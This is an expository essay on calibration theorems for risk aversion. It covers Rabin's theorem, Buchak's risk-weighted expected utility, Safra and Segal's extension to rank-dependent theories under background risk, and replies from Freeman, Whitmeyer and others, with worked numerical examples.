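# Safra and Segal's calibration results against non-expected-utility theories of risk aversion

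## Rabin's theorem and the rank-dependent way out

Risk aversion is the preference for a sure amount over a gamble that pays the same amount on average, such as $50 over a coin flip between nothing and $100. Economists and philosophers have mostly explained this preference with expected utility theory, which ranks gambles by the probability-weighted average of the utilities of their outcomes. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin proved that this explanation fails for small stakes. An expected-utility maximizer who turns down slightly favourable small bets at every level of wealth must also turn down absurdly good large ones. Theorems like this, which derive an attitude to large gambles from an attitude to small ones, are called calibration results.

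Safra and Segal's *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories* (2006; final version in *Econometrica*, 2008) extended Rabin's problem to a wide class of the rival theories to which people had naturally turned in place of expected utility. The class came to include the rank-dependent theories, one of which the philosopher Lara Buchak defends as an account of rational choice. The theorems concern sums of money, but the dispute also matters outside economics because risk aversion is a possible answer to arguments that rest on tiny chances of enormous value, including some arguments for working on AI risk.

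### Risk aversion as a bend in the utility curve

Let u(x) be the utility of having total wealth x. For a person with nothing else, a coin flip between $0 and $100 has the expected utility ½u(0) + ½u(100). To prefer a sure $50 is to have u(50) greater than that sum, and a little rearranging gives

u(50) − u(0) > u(100) − u(50).

The first $50 adds more utility than the second. If the person prefers the sure average to the gamble at every level of wealth, the whole curve must be concave, meaning that its slope, the marginal utility of a dollar, never rises as wealth grows. The converse also holds, by Jensen's inequality. So within expected utility theory, aversion to monetary risk is equivalent to diminishing marginal utility of money.

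Expected utility theory's simplicity causes its problems. It uses a single utility curve over final wealth to explain both a refusal to bet $100 and every decision about a house or a pension.

### Rabin's derivation

Take a small gamble, an even chance of losing ℓ or gaining a slightly larger sum g, and suppose that an expected-utility maximizer with wealth w turns it down. Then u(w) > ½u(w − ℓ) + ½u(w + g), or equivalently

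u(w + g) − u(w) < u(w) − u(w − ℓ).

The g dollars just above w add less utility than the ℓ dollars just below it. Concavity turns this into a statement about slopes. The upper stretch is flattest at its top end, so it adds at least g × u′(w + g). The lower stretch is steepest at its bottom end, so it adds at most ℓ × u′(w − ℓ). Put together,

u′(w + g) < (ℓ/g) × u′(w − ℓ).

The two points are ℓ + g dollars apart. So if an agent refuses the gamble throughout some range of wealth, their marginal utility falls to at most ℓ/g of its previous value with each increase of ℓ + g dollars in that range. Safra and Segal give a short proof along the same lines.

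Each step has a small effect, but the effects compound. With ℓ = 100 and g = 110, the factor is 10/11 per $210. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare show that after a hundred further steps, which raise wealth by roughly $21,000, an extra dollar is worth about 0.00007 of what it was worth at the start.

Now add up everything the agent could possibly win. Count the present marginal utility of a dollar as 1. The next $210 are worth at most 210, the $210 after that at most 210 × 10/11, and so on down a geometric series whose sum is

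210 / (1 − 10/11) = 2,310.

If a dollar at current wealth is worth 1 unit of utility, an unlimited fortune is worth less than 2,310 units to this agent. Each dollar below current wealth is worth at least 1 unit, so losing $2,310 lowers utility by at least 2,310 units. The agent would therefore reject a bet with even odds of losing $2,310 or winning any amount.

A more careful count gives Rabin's own, sharper result that the agent refuses an even chance of losing $1,000 however large the prize. Let R be the utility of the last $100 the agent owns. Because the agent refuses the gamble, the next $110 are worth less than R. By concavity, the last $100 of that $110 are worth at most 10/11 of the whole. The agent also refuses the gamble from the higher wealth level, so the following $110 are worth less than 10/11 of R. The series now shrinks every $110 instead of every $210, and all possible gains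 together are worth less than 11R. For losses, refusals at lower wealth levels imply that the value of each $100 rises by at least a tenth for every $200 lost. Losing $1,000 therefore lowers utility by at least 2R × (1 + 1.1 + 1.21 + 1.331 + 1.4641), or about 12.2R, which is more than any prize can add.

Rabin also has a version of the theorem for agents who refuse small gambles only below some level of wealth. An agent who refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 only while lifetime wealth is below $350,000 will, at $340,000, turn down an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670. Marginal utility has dropped to less than a tenth of its starting level by the time wealth reaches $350,000, and concavity keeps it from rising again.

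Safra and Segal shortened the range much further. If an agent refuses −$100/+$110 across just the next $20,000 of wealth, the agent also refuses an even chance of losing $3,450 or gaining $10 million. The same agent will not pay four cents for a 1 in 100,000 chance of $10 million, a ticket worth $100 on average. The results depend heavily on how favourable the refused gamble is. If the agent refuses −$100/+$125, the loss that outweighs the $10 million gain falls to $1,125. If the agent refuses only −$100/+$101, across a range of $40,000, the loss that outweighs a $200,000 gain is $39,586, and refusing that gamble is cautious but not absurd.

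More than two decades later, *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) still describes Rabin's critique as the most prominent in its area. Rabin's derivation is valid, but its premise is open to doubt. Brad Armendt, for example, writes in *On Risk and Rationality* that he would take the −$100/+$110 bet if he were $100,000 richer. Anyone who accepts the refusals of small bets but finds the refusals of large bets absurd has to give up some part of expected utility theory.

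### Two reasons for refusing a bet

What to give up depends on why people refuse. Lara Buchak's *Risk and Tradeoffs*, which draws largely on the 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*, compares two people who both prefer $50 to a coin flip between $0 and $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob values the second $50 as much as the first, but would rather be sure of $50 than risk getting nothing. Expected utility theory can represent either preference only with a concave utility function. That seems right for Alice but looks like a mistake for Bob, whose reason concerns the gamble as a whole and not what the dollars are worth.

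The same confusion can also occur in reverse. *What is Risk Aversion?* (2016) retells a story by Bengt Hansson about a professional gambler who refuses to swap a favourite book for an even chance of three copies or none. A decision analyst concludes that the gambler is risk averse. The gambler, who has cultivated indifference to risk throughout a career, replies that the second and third copies would be of almost no use.

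A defender of expected utility can answer that none of this psychology matters. On the view that Buchak calls constructivist, a utility function only represents a person's preferences, so a concave curve is adequate if it reproduces Bob's choice. But by Rabin's theorem, the concave curve that reproduces Bob's refusal of small bets also implies that he would refuse large bets he would in fact happily take, so it fails even as a representation. Buchak concludes that expected utility theory mistakenly combines two kinds of reason, and that a better theory must treat the second kind separately.

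### Weighting outcomes by rank

Rank-dependent utility supplies that place. In this family of theories, the weight of an outcome depends on its probability and also on its rank among the possible outcomes. The easiest way in is to rewrite expected utility from the worst outcome upwards. A gamble that yields x₂ with probability p, and otherwise the worse outcome x₁, has the expected utility

u(x₁) + p[u(x₂) − u(x₁)].

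The agent is sure of u(x₁), and has a chance p of the improvement. Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, or REU, changes one thing. A risk function r converts the probability of the improvement into the weight that the improvement gets:

REU = u(x₁) + r(p)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)].

With more than two outcomes the procedure repeats at every rung. If the outcomes run from worst to best as x₁, …, xₙ, and Pᵢ is the probability of doing at least as well as xᵢ, then

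REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The risk function r assigns a weight to each probability. It never decreases, and r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula is expected utility. A convex r, such as r(p) = p², expresses risk aversion, because an extra percentage point of probability adds more weight the more likely the improvement already is.

In *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, Buchak (2017) describes a worker choosing between a dull, stable job of utility 4 and a start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of utility 1, a 50% chance of utility 4, a 29% chance of utility 6 and a 1% chance of utility 7. Its expected utility is 4.01, so an expected-utility maximizer joins it. With r(p) = p², its value is 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1, or about 3.10, so the worker stays in the stable job. This formula gives failure a weight of 36%, although its probability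 is 20%, and gives the 1% chance of spectacular success a weight of 0.01%.

Easwaran (2026) points out in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* that REU is formally identical to the anticipated utility that John Quiggin proposed in 1982, before Buchak's book. Quiggin meant it as a description of how people choose, whereas Buchak argues that a rational agent may choose this way. Yaari (1987) developed the version with linear utility, in which r alone accounts for attitudes to risk, in *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk*.

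Linear utility also gives the cleanest reply to Rabin. Let every dollar be worth the same and let r(p) = p², so that r(½) = ¼. The small gamble is worth

−100 + 210 × ¼ = −47.5,

and the agent refuses it. Since utility is linear, current wealth drops out of the calculation, so the refusal holds at every level of wealth, exactly as Rabin's premise requires. Now take an even chance of losing L or gaining G. Its value is −L + (L + G)/4, which is positive whenever G is more than three times L. An expected-utility maximizer with the same small-stakes refusals would turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining a billion. The REU agent accepts once the prize passes $3,000.

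A risk function of p² is far more cautious than refusing the small gamble requires. An agent will refuse −$100/+$110 as long as r(½) is below 100/210, or about 0.476. With r(p) = p^1.1, the agent still refuses it but accepts any even gamble whose gain is at least 1.15 times the loss. Safra and Segal concede in their introduction that Yaari's theory can combine a fairly strong aversion to small gambles with a sensible attitude to large ones.

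This is why Buchak counts Rabin's theorem as support for REU. With a convex risk function, an agent can refuse small gambles without making absurd refusals of large ones, a pattern that expected utility cannot represent. The theorem does support REU, but it also supports theories based on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, because they too can separate small refusals from large ones. Rabin suspected that loss aversion was part of the true explanation. Buchak's solution is also somewhat rigid. An REU agent with linear utility cares about the ratio of gain to loss but not about the size of the stakes. A concave utility function can add caution about large sums, but the same r applies to every gamble once outcomes are measured in utility. Armendt asks why it should, and whether it would really be irrational to be more cautious about a gamble involving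 a slow death by torture than about one involving the equivalent of $100.

### First-order risk aversion

The arithmetic reflects a general difference in how the two theories treat very small risks. The risk premium is the amount an agent would pay to avoid a gamble, such as an even chance of winning or losing t dollars. An expected-utility maximizer with $100,000 and logarithmic utility, which is a standard smooth concave curve, would pay about $5 to avoid a flip for $1,000 and about five cents to avoid a flip for $100. Cutting the stake by a factor of ten cuts the premium by a factor of a hundred, because a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short interval and the agent is therefore nearly indifferent to small risks. For this person to refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, which is worth $5 on average, the curve would have to bend about ninety times as sharply. Rabin's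 theorem shows what that much curvature implies for larger stakes.

For the linear REU agent with r(p) = p², the premium is t/2, which is $500 for the flip at $1,000, $50 at $100 and fifty cents at $1. Segal and Spivak (1996), in *First-order risk aversion and non-differentiability*, define first-order risk aversion as a premium proportional to the stake when stakes are small. If the premium shrinks with the square of the stake, as it does for the logarithmic agent, the risk aversion is second-order. An agent can keep refusing favourable gambles as the stakes shrink towards zero only if its risk aversion is first-order.

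First-order risk aversion in REU comes from a kink. However small the stakes of a coin flip, the loss is the worse outcome and has a weight of ¾, while the gain has a weight of ¼. *Payoff Kinks in Preferences over Lotteries* finds that rank-dependent preferences necessarily have kinks in how they respond to payoffs. An expected-utility curve can also have a kink, at $50,000 say, but that kink doesn't make an agent with $60,000 first-order risk averse. The REU kink is always at whatever sum the agent is sure to have. But hardly anyone is sure of their wealth, and Safra and Segal use this background risk to derive a calibration result that applies to rank-dependent theories.

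## How Safra and Segal extend the result

Someone deciding whether to bet $100 usually faces other risks already, such as a house losing value, a job disappearing or an investment doing well. Let X be the distribution of final wealth that these risks produce if the person declines the bet. Accepting the bet replaces X with an even chance of X − ℓ and X + g. The person is therefore choosing between two slightly different distributions of final wealth, rather than between the bet and a sure sum.

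### The 2008 theorem

*Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2024) restates the theorem for agents whose preferences are risk averse and have a Gâteaux differentiable representation. If such an agent refuses a small gamble with a positive average payoff under all background risks, the agent must also refuse large gambles that are highly favourable.

Risk averse here means that the agent dislikes mean-preserving spreads, changes that make wealth more dispersed without altering its average. Gâteaux differentiability is a form of smoothness. Let V(F) be the value that the agent puts on a distribution of wealth F, and let the distribution move a small fraction t of the way from F towards another distribution H. V is Gâteaux differentiable at F if there is a function u(x; F) such that

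V((1 − t)F + tH) − V(F) = t × (average of u(x; F) under H − average of u(x; F) under F) + terms that vanish faster than t.

For small moves away from F, the agent behaves like an expected-utility maximizer with the utility function u(x; F). The economist Mark Machina, who introduced the idea in 1982, called this function the local utility at F. The local utility is the same at every distribution under expected utility theory, but it can change from one distribution to the next under other theories.

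Safra and Segal's theorem assumes much less than Rabin's about the agent's theory of choice, but it assumes that the agent refuses the gamble in more situations. Rabin's agent refuses it at every sure level of wealth, and Safra and Segal's agent also refuses it when wealth is risky, whatever its distribution. The theorem also assumes the reduction of compound lotteries, meaning that the agent merges the gamble and the background risk into one overall distribution before evaluating it. David Freeman later dropped this assumption to escape the result.

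### One utility curve becomes many

Rabin's proof adds up many small amounts of curvature in a single utility function. Outside expected utility theory, refusing the gamble at a wealth of $50,000 shows curvature in the local utility function at $50,000, and refusing it at $60,000 shows curvature in what may be a different function. Unless the functions are linked in some way, the curvature doesn't accumulate and the absurd conclusion doesn't follow.

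In their July 2006 draft, whose theorems differ from those in the published paper, Safra and Segal base the link on two of Machina's hypotheses. Both concern the ratio −u″/u′, the standard measure of how sharply a utility curve bends at a given wealth.

- Hypothesis 1: within each local utility, this ratio never rises as wealth rises.
- Hypothesis 2: if one distribution gives at least as good a chance as another of exceeding every level of wealth, its local utility bends at least as sharply at every point.

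Under Hypothesis 1, if the agent refuses the gamble at some wealth b, a local utility function near b must be concave enough there that an expected-utility maximizer with that function would also refuse. The same function must be at least as concave at lower wealth levels, so this maximizer would refuse the gamble at those levels too. Under Hypothesis 2, the agent refuses the gamble at many wealth levels, and the local utility function at each level is concave enough there to account for the refusal. Having b for certain is better than any gamble around a much lower level x, so the local utility function at b must be at least as concave at x as the local utility function at x is. This holds for every such x, so the function at b is concave enough to account for the refusals at all these levels. In both cases, Rabin's argument then applies to a single concave function.

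The draft also gives sharper results for such a curve. If an expected-utility maximizer refuses the −$100/+$110 gamble at every wealth level in a $30,000 range, then at the top of that range the agent will also refuse a gamble with a 1,699 in 1,700 chance of winning $1 million and a 1 in 1,700 chance of losing $30,000, even though its average payoff is more than $999,000. A dollar at the bottom of the range is worth about 800,000 times as much to the agent as a dollar at the top, by the same compounding as in Rabin's derivation. If the range is $50,000, the agent will give up a nearly certain $1 million to avoid a 1 in 15 million chance of losing $50,000.

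To extend these refusals to other theories, Safra and Segal must infer the agent's actual preferences from the local utility. The draft's first theorem assumes quasi-concavity, meaning that a mixture of two distributions is never worse than the worse of the two. Given either hypothesis, the agent then refuses the same large gambles, with the payoffs shifted by no more than g. If the opposite of either hypothesis holds, the agent absurdly refuses gambles with a large possible gain, and the odds change from even to three to one against winning. A second theorem replaces quasi-concavity with Gâteaux differentiability and keeps Hypothesis 2. It already involves a little background risk, because the agent refuses −$100/+$110 while also facing a 0.2% chance of ending up at the bottom of a $40,000 range. This agent prefers the top of the range for sure to a 99.8% chance of $340 million with a 0.2%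 chance of falling $40,000.

How much this proves depends on the hypotheses, and the evidence for them is mixed. They fit many known violations of expected utility, including the Allais paradox, in which people pay more for the last percentage point of certainty than expected utility allows. But Safra and Segal call the experimental evidence on Hypothesis 2 inconclusive, since some experiments found violations of it. As Mu and colleagues state it, the 2008 theorem replaces both hypotheses with the assumption that the person refuses the gamble under every background risk.

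### Theories with a kink

The draft's method breaks down where local utilities have kinks. Its own counterexample is a simple case of disappointment aversion, a theory due to Faruk Gul in which outcomes below the value of the whole gamble count for more than outcomes above it. An agent who is sure of wealth w uses the utility function

u_w(x) = the smaller of x and (w + x)/2,

so a dollar gained is worth half as much as a dollar lost. The agent refuses −$100/+g whenever g is less than $200, at every level of wealth, yet accepts an even chance of losing L or gaining G whenever G is more than 2L. Nothing absurd follows. The kink moves along with w, so the refusals at different levels of wealth never have to fit on one curve.

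An REU agent with linear utility and r(½) = ⅓ makes the same choices among coin flips at sure wealth. The draft therefore excludes both rank-dependent utility and disappointment aversion, and notes that such theories need a different argument, based on the gambles people refuse when they face background risk.

The 2008 theorem applies to rank-dependent utility but not to Gul's theory, because Gul's theory is not Gâteaux differentiable. In a 2009 paper on betweenness theories, Safra and Segal note that rank-dependent utility is Gâteaux differentiable even though its local utilities are not differentiable. The value of a distribution changes smoothly as the distribution does, but the local utility at a given distribution can have a corner. The hypotheses, which require a well-defined u″, therefore don't apply to rank-dependent utility.

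The 2009 paper reaches this result by assuming betweenness, which means that a mixture of two distributions always ranks between them. Gul's theory has this property. Under betweenness, one local utility serves for all the distributions that the agent finds as good as a sure w. One such distribution might be a background risk with one possible outcome above w and one below. If the agent refuses to add the small gamble to this risk, an expected-utility maximizer with the shared local utility would refuse the gamble at one or both of the outcomes. By varying the outcomes, Safra and Segal show that this maximizer would refuse it either throughout a range above w or throughout a range below. Refusals throughout either range are enough to imply an absurd one. The proof uses neither Machina's hypotheses nor Gâteaux differentiability.

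### A rank-dependent agent with uncertain wealth

For REU the local utility has a simple form. Suppose that the agent has a probability P of ending up with more than x. A slight increase in P raises the weight on the next dollar by r′(P) times the increase, and that dollar is worth u′(x). The slope of the local utility at x is therefore

u′(x) × r′(P).

If the agent is sure of w, then P is 1 just below w and 0 just above it. With r(p) = p², for which r′(p) = 2p, the second factor drops from 2 to 0 at w. This kink lets the agent refuse small gambles. If wealth is instead spread evenly over a $10,000 range, the factor falls from 2 to 0 gradually across that range, and by only 0.042 over a stretch of $210. Its average over the range is exactly 1, as it is for every smooth risk function, because r rises from 0 to 1 as the probability does.

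A simple case, not one of Safra and Segal's examples, shows how much difference this makes. Let utility be linear and r(p) = p². If one draw from a distribution exceeds x with probability P, two independent draws both exceed x with probability P², so REU is the expected value of the smaller of two draws. The smaller of two numbers is their average minus half the gap between them, so REU equals the mean minus half the expected gap.

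With sure wealth, −$100/+$110 raises the mean by $5 and the expected gap by $105, which gives −$47.50, as before.

Now let wealth be uniform over a range of $10,000. Two draws of wealth are already $3,333 apart on average. If the gamble adds $110 to one and subtracts $100 from the other, it is as likely to bring them closer together as to push them further apart, unless they were within $210 of each other to begin with. That happens only about 4% of the time. The expected gap grows by just $2.19, which costs the agent $1.09, and the gamble raises REU by about $3.91. For a background of width B, as long as B is at least $210, the change in REU is

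5 − 11,025/B + 771,750/B².

| Width of background wealth | Change in REU from taking −$100/+$110 |
|---|---|
| $0 | −$47.50 |
| $1,000 | −$5.25 |
| $2,133 | $0 |
| $10,000 | +$3.91 |
| $100,000 | +$4.89 |

The agent starts to accept the bet when the uncertainty in its wealth has a width of about $2,133, or a standard deviation of roughly $616. Anyone who owns a house or a pension fund faces more uncertainty than that. An agent who is cautious about small bets when its wealth is certain is therefore close to risk neutral under ordinary uncertainty.

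The result doesn't depend on linear utility. In *Dynamic Mixture-Averse Preferences*, Sarver (2018) considers a rank-dependent agent with logarithmic utility and wealth of $300,000, who gives the worse side of a coin flip a weight of 0.6. When that wealth is certain, the agent needs a gain of $150.06 to accept an even chance of losing $100. When the agent also faces an independent even chance of gaining or losing $7,000, the required gain falls to $100.03. The required gain falls proportionally less for larger gambles. With a possible loss of $20,000, it falls from $32,710 to $28,855.

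In Sarver's example, the agent's wealth has only two possible levels before the gamble. That is enough to remove the aversion to small bets because Sarver's weighting function produces a kink only at the median of the distribution, and the median is now $7,000 away from either level. An agent with r(p) = p² would still have a kink at each level and, with linear utility, would refuse −$100/+$110, which lowers REU by $21.25. So for most risk functions, a background risk must be spread out as well as large to remove the aversion to small bets. Real uncertainty about wealth is usually spread out because it comes from many sources at once.

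These examples fit a result that John Quiggin proved in 2003. As Freeman (2017) summarizes it in *Risk Taking with Background Risk under Recursive Rank-Dependent Utility*, adding a background risk that is not favourable on average reduces the risk aversion of a risk-averse rank-dependent agent who has linear utility and merges all risks into one distribution.

### How Rabin's steps return

If an REU agent still refuses the small gamble when the background risk is wide, the refusal must come from the concavity of u, because the risk function can no longer explain it. The same example shows how much concavity a refusal requires.

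Keep r(p) = p², but let u be any increasing concave function. Let wealth be uniform between A and A + B, where B is large. Across most of this range, taking the gamble raises the chance of exceeding x by 5/B. It lowers that chance only within $100 of the bottom, between A − 100 and A + 100. Added up over those $200, the reductions come to 5,000/B. The square of a probability changes at most twice as fast as the probability itself, and marginal utility in this stretch is at most u′(A − 100). The cost of the gamble is therefore at most

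10,000 × u′(A − 100)/B.

In the lower half of the range, the agent is more likely than not to exceed x, so the square changes at least as fast as the probability. The benefit of the gamble is therefore at least

5 × [u(A + B/2) − u(A + 110)]/B.

The agent refuses only if the cost exceeds the benefit, which requires

u(A + B/2) − u(A + 110) < 2,000 × u′(A − 100).

B cancels out of the right-hand side, so however wide the background is, everything the agent could gain up to its midpoint must be worth less than about 2,000 times as much as one dollar at the bottom. Similarly, in Rabin's derivation, an unlimited fortune was worth less than 2,310 times as much as a present dollar.

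Suppose the agent refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 when wealth is uniform over a range of $1 million. Suppose the same agent now has a sure wealth of A − 100, and scale utility so that a dollar there is worth 1. The next $500,000 add less than 2,210 to utility in total, and each dollar lost lowers it by at least 1. With weights of ¾ on the loss and ¼ on the gain, the agent refuses an even chance of losing $740 or gaining $500,000. A single refusal of a small bet implies this, provided that the background is wide. Convexity of r now makes the problem worse, because it adds caution to a utility curve that is already implausibly concave.

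### The resulting dilemma

A calibration result for rank-dependent utility does not strictly need background risk. William Neilson published one in 2001, and *Small Stakes Risk Aversion in the Laboratory* (Harrison, Lau and colleagues, 2017) lists it beside Safra and Segal's. One way to get such a result is to adjust the probability of winning, p, so that r(p) = ½. An REU agent then evaluates the gamble exactly as an expected-utility maximizer evaluates a coin flip, and refusing it at every level of wealth leads to Rabin's conclusion. With r(p) = p², p must be about 71%. The −$100/+$110 gamble is then worth $48 on average, and few people would refuse it. With the milder r(p) = p^1.1, p is about 53% and the gamble is worth about $12, so a refusal is easier to imagine. Background risk gives the stronger argument because it leaves the original coin flip unchanged.

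*Calibration Results for Incomplete Preferences* (Safra and Segal, 2020) extends the problem to agents who cannot rank every pair of options. The problem is plainest, though, for rank-dependent theories. Buchak's reply to Rabin works for an agent whose wealth is certain, but an agent who takes ordinary uncertainty about wealth into account must either accept small favourable gambles or refuse excellent large ones.

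Accepting the −$100/+$110 bet is not irrational, and an REU agent with linear utility accepts it. But then REU no longer explains why people turn it down, since their wealth is uncertain too. Buchak could reply that REU is a theory of what rational agents may do, and that people who refuse such bets are making a mistake. But an expected-utility theorist could have said the same about Rabin's examples.

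The theorem leaves open whether a theory can explain aversion to small gambles when background risk is moderate. Sarver describes agents whose degree of risk aversion adjusts to the size of the risk they face. One of them, with the same ±$7,000 of background risk, still needs a possible gain of $105.25 to risk losing $100, but needs only $29,258 to risk losing $20,000. Sarver acknowledges that the problem would return for these agents if the background risk were large enough, and Mu and colleagues prove that some background risks would make anyone who prefers more money to less accept the small gamble.

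Safra and Segal's own explanation, in their early draft *Are Universal Preferences Possible?*, is broader. They suggest that the mistake may be to assume that people have a single preference over final wealth that governs all their choices, from a $100 bet to a pension.

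## Objections to the premises, and the replies

### How widely people refuse small bets

The premise of Rabin's theorem is that an agent refuses the small gamble across a range of wealth levels. The economists Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Roberto Serrano argued in 2006 that this requires an unrealistic amount of risk aversion. An expected-utility maximizer who refuses −$100/+$110 must have an absolute risk aversion, −u″/u′, of at least about 1/1,100 per dollar somewhere close to current wealth. Relative risk aversion is this figure multiplied by wealth, so refusing at $300,000 requires about 270, while economists usually put it below 10. Someone with a relative risk aversion of 10 would stop refusing the bet at a wealth of around $11,000. On this view, the absurd results come from a premise that real people don't satisfy.

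But wealthy people do refuse such bets. Mu and colleagues cite a survey by Barberis, Huang and Thaler of clients of a US bank, whose median wealth was above $10 million. In the survey, 71% refused a hypothetical bet with an even chance of losing $500 or gaining $550. A utility curve could explain this refusal at a wealth of $10 million only if relative risk aversion were about 1,800.

But the survey compares different people, and Armendt objects to this step. If economists fit one utility curve to a whole market of rich and poor people, refusals at every wealth level cause the trouble that Rabin describes. One person's utility curve, however, represents only that person's present preferences, including preferences about what to do if they were richer. Armendt's present preferences include taking the bet if $100,000 richer, but actually becoming richer might change that preference.

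This objection works only if the person would start accepting the bet before becoming $20,000 richer. In Safra and Segal's calculations, refusing it across that range already implies absurd refusals, so what the person would do with an extra $100,000 is irrelevant. In *Resolving Rabin's paradox*, Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues (2020) add that if most people who are €11 richer than you refuse the bet, you would probably refuse it with €11 more. They also describe an experiment by Cox, Sadiraj and others in which 41 German students chose between a sure sum and a gamble that could pay more or less than that sum. The sure sums ranged from €3,000 to €110,000, and there was a small chance that a choice would count for real. Most students took the sure sum at each level.

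The premise of the 2008 theorem, that the agent refuses the bet under every background risk, is much stronger. Peter Wakker called it restrictive and empirically implausible. That seems right, and a rank-dependent agent with linear utility can't satisfy the premise. But rejecting it doesn't save the rank-dependent explanation of why people refuse small bets, because fairly ordinary uncertainty about wealth was enough to make the agents in the previous section accept the bet.

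### What a refusal reveals about beliefs

Rabin also assumes that the agent believes the coin is fair. Whitmeyer (2025), in *Calibrating the Subjective*, drops this assumption but keeps expected utility over final wealth. The agent has a personal probability of winning, which an observer doesn't know, and money may be worth more to the agent in one state of the world than in the other.

Suppose this agent refuses to risk β for a gain of α throughout some range of wealth. Whitmeyer proves that the agent must then refuse another bet on the same event, with loss β̂ and gain α̂, only if

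β̂ ≥ β and α̂/β̂ ≤ α/β.

So refusing −$100/+$110 implies refusing −$200/+$220, but does not imply refusing −$1,000/+$1 million. The absurd conclusions disappear because pessimism can explain the refusal without curvature in the utility function. An agent with linear utility who puts the chance of winning at 47% refuses −$100/+$110 at every wealth level but accepts −$1,000/+$1,200.

The trouble is that a coin has two sides. Anyone who gives heads 47% must give tails 53%, and the same bet on tails is then worth $11.30. People who turn down the bet on heads would presumably turn it down on tails as well, and that is enough to bring Rabin's argument back. Let a(x) be the marginal utility of wealth x if the coin lands heads, multiplied by the agent's probability of heads, and let b(x) be the same for tails. By the same steps as in Rabin's derivation, refusing both bets throughout a range gives

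a(x + 210) ≤ (10/11) × b(x) and b(x + 210) ≤ (10/11) × a(x).

Put together, a(x + 420) ≤ (10/11)² × a(x), which is Rabin's rate of decline.

Whitmeyer's result therefore shows that an observer can infer little from a single refused bet, but it doesn't explain a general reluctance to bet on coins. When wealth is certain, REU explains this reluctance better, because the risk function gives extra weight to the loss whichever side the agent bets on.

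### Keeping the gamble apart from other risks

Freeman (2015), in *Calibration without Reduction for Non-Expected Utility*, rejects a different premise, the reduction of compound lotteries. Freeman's agent treats the gamble and the background risk as two stages. The agent first works out the sure sums that the background risk is worth after a win and after a loss, and then evaluates the gamble over those two sums.

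The agent from the previous section has linear utility, r(p) = p² and wealth spread evenly over $10,000. Winning raises the value of the background risk by exactly $110, and losing lowers it by exactly $100. With a weight of ¼ on winning, the gamble is worth −$47.50, the same as with sure wealth, rather than the +$3.91 it was worth when the agent merged the two risks. The width of the background risk no longer matters, so the agent refuses small bets under all the background risks that people face. The agent still accepts any coin flip whose gain is more than three times the loss. Freeman proves that a broad class of theories can combine sensible attitudes to small and large risks in this way.

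Some evidence suggests that people do evaluate risks in two stages. Freeman cites laboratory experiments in which most participants did not reduce compound lotteries, and other studies in which background risk made people more cautious. Quiggin's result predicts that background risk makes a linear rank-dependent agent who merges risks less cautious, so the evidence favours the two-stage version. This evidence doesn't settle whether a rational agent may evaluate risks in two stages, and Freeman describes the alternative, merging the stages by the laws of probability, as "normatively-appealing". Buchak would also have to change REU to use this reply, because the formula takes the probabilities of final outcomes as its input and so merges the risks automatically.

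### How noise can make a bet dominant

Keeping risks apart can lead an agent to choose a stochastically dominated distribution of wealth, and the result that shows this assumes almost nothing about the agent. One distribution stochastically dominates another if, for every level of wealth, it gives at least as good a chance of exceeding that level, and for some levels a better chance. Nearly every theory of choice, including expected utility and REU, recommends the dominant distribution. Mu and colleagues prove that with enough independent background risk, accepting a small favourable gamble produces the dominant distribution.

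The gamble −$100/+$110 can change whether wealth ends up below a given level a in two ways. Winning lifts wealth out of the range below a if it would otherwise have been in the $110 just below a, and losing drops it into that range if it would otherwise have been in the $100 just above a. If all these outcomes are about equally likely, the gamble lowers the chance of ending up below a, because winning covers the wider band. This may fail at the bottom of the distribution, where lower outcomes are rarer and the band above a may hold more probability than the band below. The gamble is dominant if outcomes become rarer slowly enough as wealth falls.

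A Laplace distribution, which has an exponential tail on each side, makes this easy to calculate. Let λ be the number of dollars over which the lower tail shrinks by a factor of e, about 2.7. For any a far enough down that tail, the gamble multiplies the chance of ending up below a by

½(e^(100/λ) + e^(−110/λ)).

When λ is $500, this factor is 1.012, so accepting makes very bad outcomes 1.2% more likely. When λ is $1,500, it is 0.9991, so accepting makes even the worst outcomes slightly less likely. The factor equals 1 when λ is about $1,100, which corresponds to a standard deviation of $1,557. The same $1,100 appeared in the calculation of risk aversion above, and Mu and colleagues show why. They prove that the bet is dominant if an imaginary expected-utility maximizer, whose utility curve is a mirror image of the background distribution, would accept it at every wealth level.

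The noise required depends on the shape of the distribution. For a logistic distribution, the threshold for the −$100/+$110 gamble is a standard deviation of $1,997. For a normal distribution with a mean of $100,000, it is $10,498, assuming wealth can't fall below zero. Mu and colleagues estimate that $100,000 in an S&P 500 index fund has a standard deviation of about $1,000 over a day and $15,000 over a year. A year of ordinary stock market risk is therefore enough in all three cases.

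The theorem needs a background distribution with no worst outcome. If the agent's wealth can't fall below $50,000 without the gamble but can fall to $49,900 with it, someone who cares only about the worst case will refuse. Mu and colleagues reply that few people would turn down a very favourable bet for that reason. They also prove a version for agents with limited liability, such as people protected by bankruptcy law, whose losses stop counting at some floor. This version covers normal distributions, whose tails are too thin for the original theorem.

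One objection is that an agent with constant absolute risk aversion is a counterexample, since the agent's choices don't depend on wealth and so shouldn't depend on background risk. But when the background risk has a heavy enough tail to make the bet dominant, the agent's expected utility is minus infinity with or without the bet, so expected utility can't rank the two options.

It follows that no theory can combine small-stakes risk aversion, respect for stochastic dominance and attention to plausible background risk. Freeman's agent gives up dominance. With a λ of $1,500, the agent refuses a coin flip that loses $100 or wins $110, even though accepting would raise the chance of ending up above any given level of wealth. A defender can reply that this kind of dominance compares only overall probabilities. Someone who accepts and loses still ends up $100 poorer than if they had declined,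 so a single refusal doesn't throw money away for certain.

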